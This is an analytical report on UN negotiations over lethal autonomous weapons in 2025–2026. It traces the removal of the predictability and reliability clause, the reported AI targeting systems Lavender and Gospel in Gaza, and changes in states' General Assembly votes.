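|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier draft, probably May 2025 | Effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" | Long in the text, according to Austria | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| December 2025 | Absent | Present | Same phrase, with five measures |
| June–July 2026 | Restored in paragraph 39(c), with "adequately" | Present in paragraph 32 | Human judgement and control, with four measures |
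| Report of 4 September 2026 | Absent | Absent | "Control and human judgment", with fewer specific measures |

In the December draft, the GGE on LAWS kept something close to predictability. Besides the ban, it asked states to ensure that a weapon's effects could be "adequately anticipated and controlled" by those responsible for it. But the draft omitted the four contested words, which contradicts Brazil's later statement that every previous version of the rolling text referred to predictability and reliability. On 2 September, France and Stop Killer Robots both welcomed the return of these concepts.

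The chair's editing may have made the clause harder to keep. In early August he suggested removing "adequately" because it was ambiguous, and extending the clause from a weapon's operation to its effects. Türkiye objected that "absolute predictability" was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. France, which supported the clause, also wanted "adequately" back. Norway thought that a good-faith reader wouldn't take the unqualified word to mean certainty, but was willing to restore the qualifier if it helped.

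A number would have been clearer than "adequately", but the December draft set no maximum error rate. The versions of the clause before and after it had only the adverb, and no state proposed a figure in that morning's debate. The CCW has set numerical limits before. Under the technical annex to its 1996 mines protocol, no more than 10% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

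Autonomous weapons would be harder to regulate this way. A manufacturer can measure how often a mine's timer fails, and the rate shouldn't vary greatly from place to place, but the error rate of a target-recognition system can change with the weather, the terrain and the enemy's attempts to deceive it. A developer needs about 300 tests without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. States would also have to agree on what counts as an error and show each other some evidence, and Türkiye insisted that the report should not require anyone to share source code or training data. A numerical limit might be workable for a weapon that attacks only one distinctive type of radar, but much less so for one with many kinds of target.

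### The last two days

On Thursday 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft that still contained the predictability clause. According to the United Nations record of that session, he said he had added an explanation of what the concepts required because the clause mattered to so many delegations. Russia called the draft a step in the right direction. The United States said it was a strong enough basis for further work and that the main remaining task was to get the law right. Switzerland and Brazil warned against any further dilution.

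The group met behind closed doors for much of Friday. The Washington Post reported on 26 September, according to IANS, that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text that day. It said they removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a reference to ethical considerations, and a provision for humans to review military targets that AI had identified. The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not respond to its requests for comment.

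Much of this fits the public record. The clause was in Thursday's draft but not in the adopted report, and Austria complained the following week that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. But states other than Russia and the United States also wanted cuts. China had asked on Wednesday to delete "predictable", and Canada had wanted to move the reference to ethics to a list of possible guidance. The two governments' public statements that week don't explain why "reliable" was also removed.

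The account of the third deletion may be too strong. The December draft called for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. It did not call for anyone to review each target, which its own definition of a LAWS ruled out.

A requirement for a human to authorise major changes to mission parameters also apparently disappeared within hours. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye was still interpreting a paragraph about mission parameters that a human had authorised in advance in a statement before Friday's evening session. A week later, Norway listed this requirement among the things missing from the report.

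### What the report kept

In den Bosch called the outcome "a monumental result". He had reason to be pleased with any outcome, since he had told reporters in March that consensus was difficult even on non-binding elements, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The United States singled out two advances: the paragraphs on control and human judgement, and the first agreed description of a LAWS.

The description is also a gain for supporters of regulation. It depends on what a system can do, and the chair recorded that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or main function. So a government can't exempt a weapon by saying it built the weapon for something else. The chair also clarified that the exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets" covers a formation that the attackers have identified themselves, but not a whole class of objects, such as all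 tanks, from which the weapon would choose.

The report is less specific about control. It says that control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law of armed conflict, and Italy noted that people may exercise them directly or indirectly. The report also keeps a weaker version of the predictability clause, requiring that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

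Five governments that joined the consensus said what they thought it had cost:

- Brazil regretted the loss of the ban on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate or limit.
- Norway said the report listed only some of the measures needed to keep humans in control.
- Ireland missed the ethical perspectives and the legal reviews of modified weapons.
- Mexico wanted a clearer definition of human judgement and control, and firmer provisions on bias.
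- Cuba said the report failed to reflect the two-tier approach.

France and Spain disagreed with Cuba on the last point and said that the report did separate prohibitions from regulations. They were right about its structure, since the report keeps general prohibitions drawn from IHL, but it no longer contains the ban that would have applied most directly to unpredictable weapons.

States also interpret the remaining text differently. Before the adoption, Türkiye said for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and don't require constant direct control. It added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Austria, which joined the same consensus, said the following week that the agreed elements should be the basis for negotiating a protocol.

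## Whether the reports from Gaza changed positions

In late 2023 and early 2024, journalists reported that Israel was using AI to pick out buildings and people to attack in Gaza. Campaigners now cite Gaza when they argue for new rules, but there is little sign in the UN voting record that the reports changed any government's position. The reported systems fall outside the Geneva group's definition of an autonomous weapon, and other causes better explain the best-known changes of vote, by the United States, Israel and India.

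### Gospel and Lavender

Both investigations came from +972 Magazine, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. The first appeared on 30 November 2023 and described Gospel ("Habsora" in Hebrew), a system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets. According to the extract in Longreads (2023), Gospel could "generate" targets almost automatically and far faster than was possible before. A person still looked at each target before an attack, but didn't need to spend long on it.

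The second investigation covered Lavender, a system that marks people. Yuval Abraham, who wrote it, spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting themselves, according to Common Dreams. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported that at its peak the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and found it right about a person's links to Hamas in roughly 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt its lists without checking the reasons for each name. The officers said they typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that it was a man. A third system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked man went home, often to his family, according to The Conversation.

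A 20-second check like this would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake but not a male civilian, so it would miss most of the errors that matter. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been wrongly marked. This estimate is rough because the sample may not have resembled the full list. The army also didn't necessarily attack everyone on it.

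The Israeli army denied using AI to determine who is a militant. It told +972 that the systems were auxiliary tools for intelligence officers, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful under army directives and international law. It described Lavender to the Guardian as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The officers were anonymous and the army has not opened its records, so outsiders can't easily determine how thorough the reviews were. But the officers and the army both say that a person approved the strikes.

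### Why the Geneva definition leaves them out

That point of agreement makes both of them decision-support systems, which the talks do not cover because a person decides whether to attack. Fortune (2024) drew the same distinction the day after the Lavender report, noting that warnings about AI in war had mostly concerned "Terminator-style" weapons. Even if states had adopted the July 2026 draft in full, including its clause on predictable and reliable functions, it would not have applied to Lavender.

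There is a reasonable case for a wider scope. A 20-second check looks much like the approval by reflex that the 2018 US working paper criticised. If human control is meant to ensure that somebody assesses whether an attack is lawful, it seems odd to regulate weapons that attack without this assessment but ignore a procedure that reduces it to a formality. However, it is hard to decide where a wider scope should end, because armies also use software to sort intelligence, draw maps and schedule aircraft, and all of it can influence who gets attacked. A wider scope would also give governments more to disagree about in a body where any one of them can block the result.

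The Geneva group kept the narrower scope. Its final report contains an exception for targets that a person chooses, and that exception would cover Lavender as both the officers and the army described it. The group may have come closest to regulating such systems with the provision on human review of AI-identified targets, but American and Russian diplomats reportedly removed it on the last day.

Decision-support systems fit better in a separate UN discussion of military AI. The General Assembly's first resolution on that subject, in 2024, asked for states' views with a focus on uses other than LAWS. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records the next step, a vote on 1 December 2025 to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, which passed 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions. Israel, Russia, the United States, Burundi and North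 Korea voted against, so Israel opposed the talks in which other governments could most easily raise Lavender. Those talks are for sharing views, and the resolution gave nobody a mandate to write rules.

Campaigners also make this distinction. In its August 2026 briefing, Stop Killer Robots discussed Gaza separately from the autonomous weapons in Ukraine, listing Gaza and American operations in Iran as cases where reports had linked "military AI more broadly" to serious harm to civilians.

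### What would count as a change

A fair test of whether the reports changed a state's position is whether it changed its vote or its wording and gave Gaza as a reason. Condemning Israel's use of AI doesn't show a change, because many governments already wanted a treaty. Palestine, for example, had especially strong reason to object to Lavender, but it had already co-sponsored a draft protocol on autonomous weapons in May 2023, months before the war began.

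The same problem affects the submissions in the Secretary-General's 2024 report, A/79/88. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted 58 submissions representing more than 73 countries, and another 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups. A government that mentioned Gaza in its submission would count as having changed its position only if it had asked for something different before.

The war in Gaza can't have started the call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly appealed for one on 5 October 2023, two days before the Hamas attack that began the war. Deen (2026) wrote in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that the growing use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars had "triggered a call for a treaty". Those wars may well have made the existing call more urgent.

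### The votes from 2023 to 2026

The Assembly's disarmament committee votes on a draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly normally votes some weeks later. Attendance differs between the two, so the totals aren't interchangeable. Each total below gives votes for, votes against and abstentions. The three countries' votes are from the full Assembly except where marked, and the 2026 row covers only the committee vote of 29 October.

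| Year | What the text asked for | Committee | Full Assembly | United States | Israel | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on states' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Yes | Abstained | No |
| 2024 | Informal talks in New York, open to all states | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| 2025 | CCW parties to finish the elements, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | No | No | Yes (committee) |
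| 2026 | CCW parties to "advance to negotiations" | 163–5–9 | – | No (committee) | No (committee) | Not among the five against (committee) |

The Gospel report came out between the first year's two votes, which allows a small before-and-after comparison. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), the committee approved the draft on 1 November. The United States voted yes, Israel abstained and India voted no, and all three repeated those votes in the full Assembly on 22 December. Lavender was still unknown to the public, so resolution 78/241 can't have been a response to it.

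Yes votes in the full UN General Assembly rose by 14 from 2023 to 2024, but the roll calls show that attendance explains the rise. This makes it weak evidence of a Gaza effect. Seventeen of the states that voted yes in 2024 had not voted in 2023. Among those that voted both times, only four moved to yes, while seven moved from yes to an abstention.

The four were Madagascar, Mali, Niger and the United Arab Emirates. They are the states most likely to have been influenced by the reports from Gaza, because they changed position after the Lavender report and in the direction campaigners wanted. But the roll call doesn't record their reasons, and timing alone doesn't show that the reports caused the change.

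Support has hardly changed in the committee, where the most recent votes can be compared. The yes votes went from 164 to 161, 156 and then 163, although the 2026 text was the first of the four to call directly for negotiations. These totals are a crude measure, since a government can harden its language without changing its vote, but they suggest there was no large shift after April 2024.

### Washington, Jerusalem and New Delhi

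The change of administration in Washington explains the shift in the American vote better than the reports from Gaza do. The United States voted yes in December 2024, eight months after the Lavender report, and no in 2025, after President Trump had returned to office. The resolutions' wording probably mattered less. The 2024 resolution set up new talks in New York, while the 2025 one only encouraged "further exchanges". Stop Killer Robots complained in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that the text did not say what form these should take. The 2025 resolution did mention future negotiations, which could have put off some governments, but the United States also opposed that year's military AI resolution, which asked for little more than informal meetings.

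American policy moved less than the new vote suggests. The United States had resisted a binding treaty long before 2025, and its earlier yes votes committed it only to a report and some talks. In November 2026, Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) listed the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding measures and about 100 countries as supporters.

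Israel went from abstaining to voting no in the same year as the United States, and it seems more likely that Israel was following Washington than reacting to scrutiny of its conduct in Gaza. Israel was still abstaining in December 2024, when the Lavender report was well known. On the day of the 2025 vote, the two were also the only countries to oppose a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space. The scrutiny may still have made Israel more hostile to any UN text on autonomous weapons, in which case the reports had the opposite effect from the one campaigners hoped for.

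India moved the other way, from no to an abstention in 2024 and then to yes in 2025. Explaining the 2025 vote in *India's Explanation of Vote* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025), India thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the right forum. That explanation fits the 2025 text, which dropped the New York talks and sent the work back to Geneva. It fits the 2024 vote less well, because India softened its position then on a text that created those talks. Neither change is evidence of whether the reports from Gaza affected India's position.

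Russia voted no throughout, and its stated reason barely changed. In 2023 it objected that the resolution would undermine the CCW's work, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) made the same objection to the new text.

### Ukraine and Iran

The war in Ukraine may have caused one group of switches. Seven states moved from yes to an abstention in 2024, and all but Nicaragua border Russia, Belarus or Ukraine. Those six (Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania) may not have wanted to encourage limits on weapons that Ukraine was using or might soon need.

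This explanation has two problems. Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both voted yes. By December 2025 only Poland was still abstaining, though the war continued and the text now mentioned negotiations. An objection to holding talks in New York would fit the pattern at least as well, because the 2025 resolution no longer asked for talks there. Some governments may have had both concerns.

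The reports about Iran came too late to explain any vote before 2026, but they may have contributed to a later increase in support for negotiations in Geneva. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), published by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, records a rise from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. However, the GGE's mandate was also about to expire, and governments that wanted a treaty had to say so before the Review Conference. The 42 states had also based their joint statement on the draft rather than on any war, arguing that the rolling text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations".

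The reports about Iran did not reduce the opposition either. According to Løvold, the five states that voted against in committee in October 2026 were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. All five had also voted against the resolution in the full Assembly the previous December.
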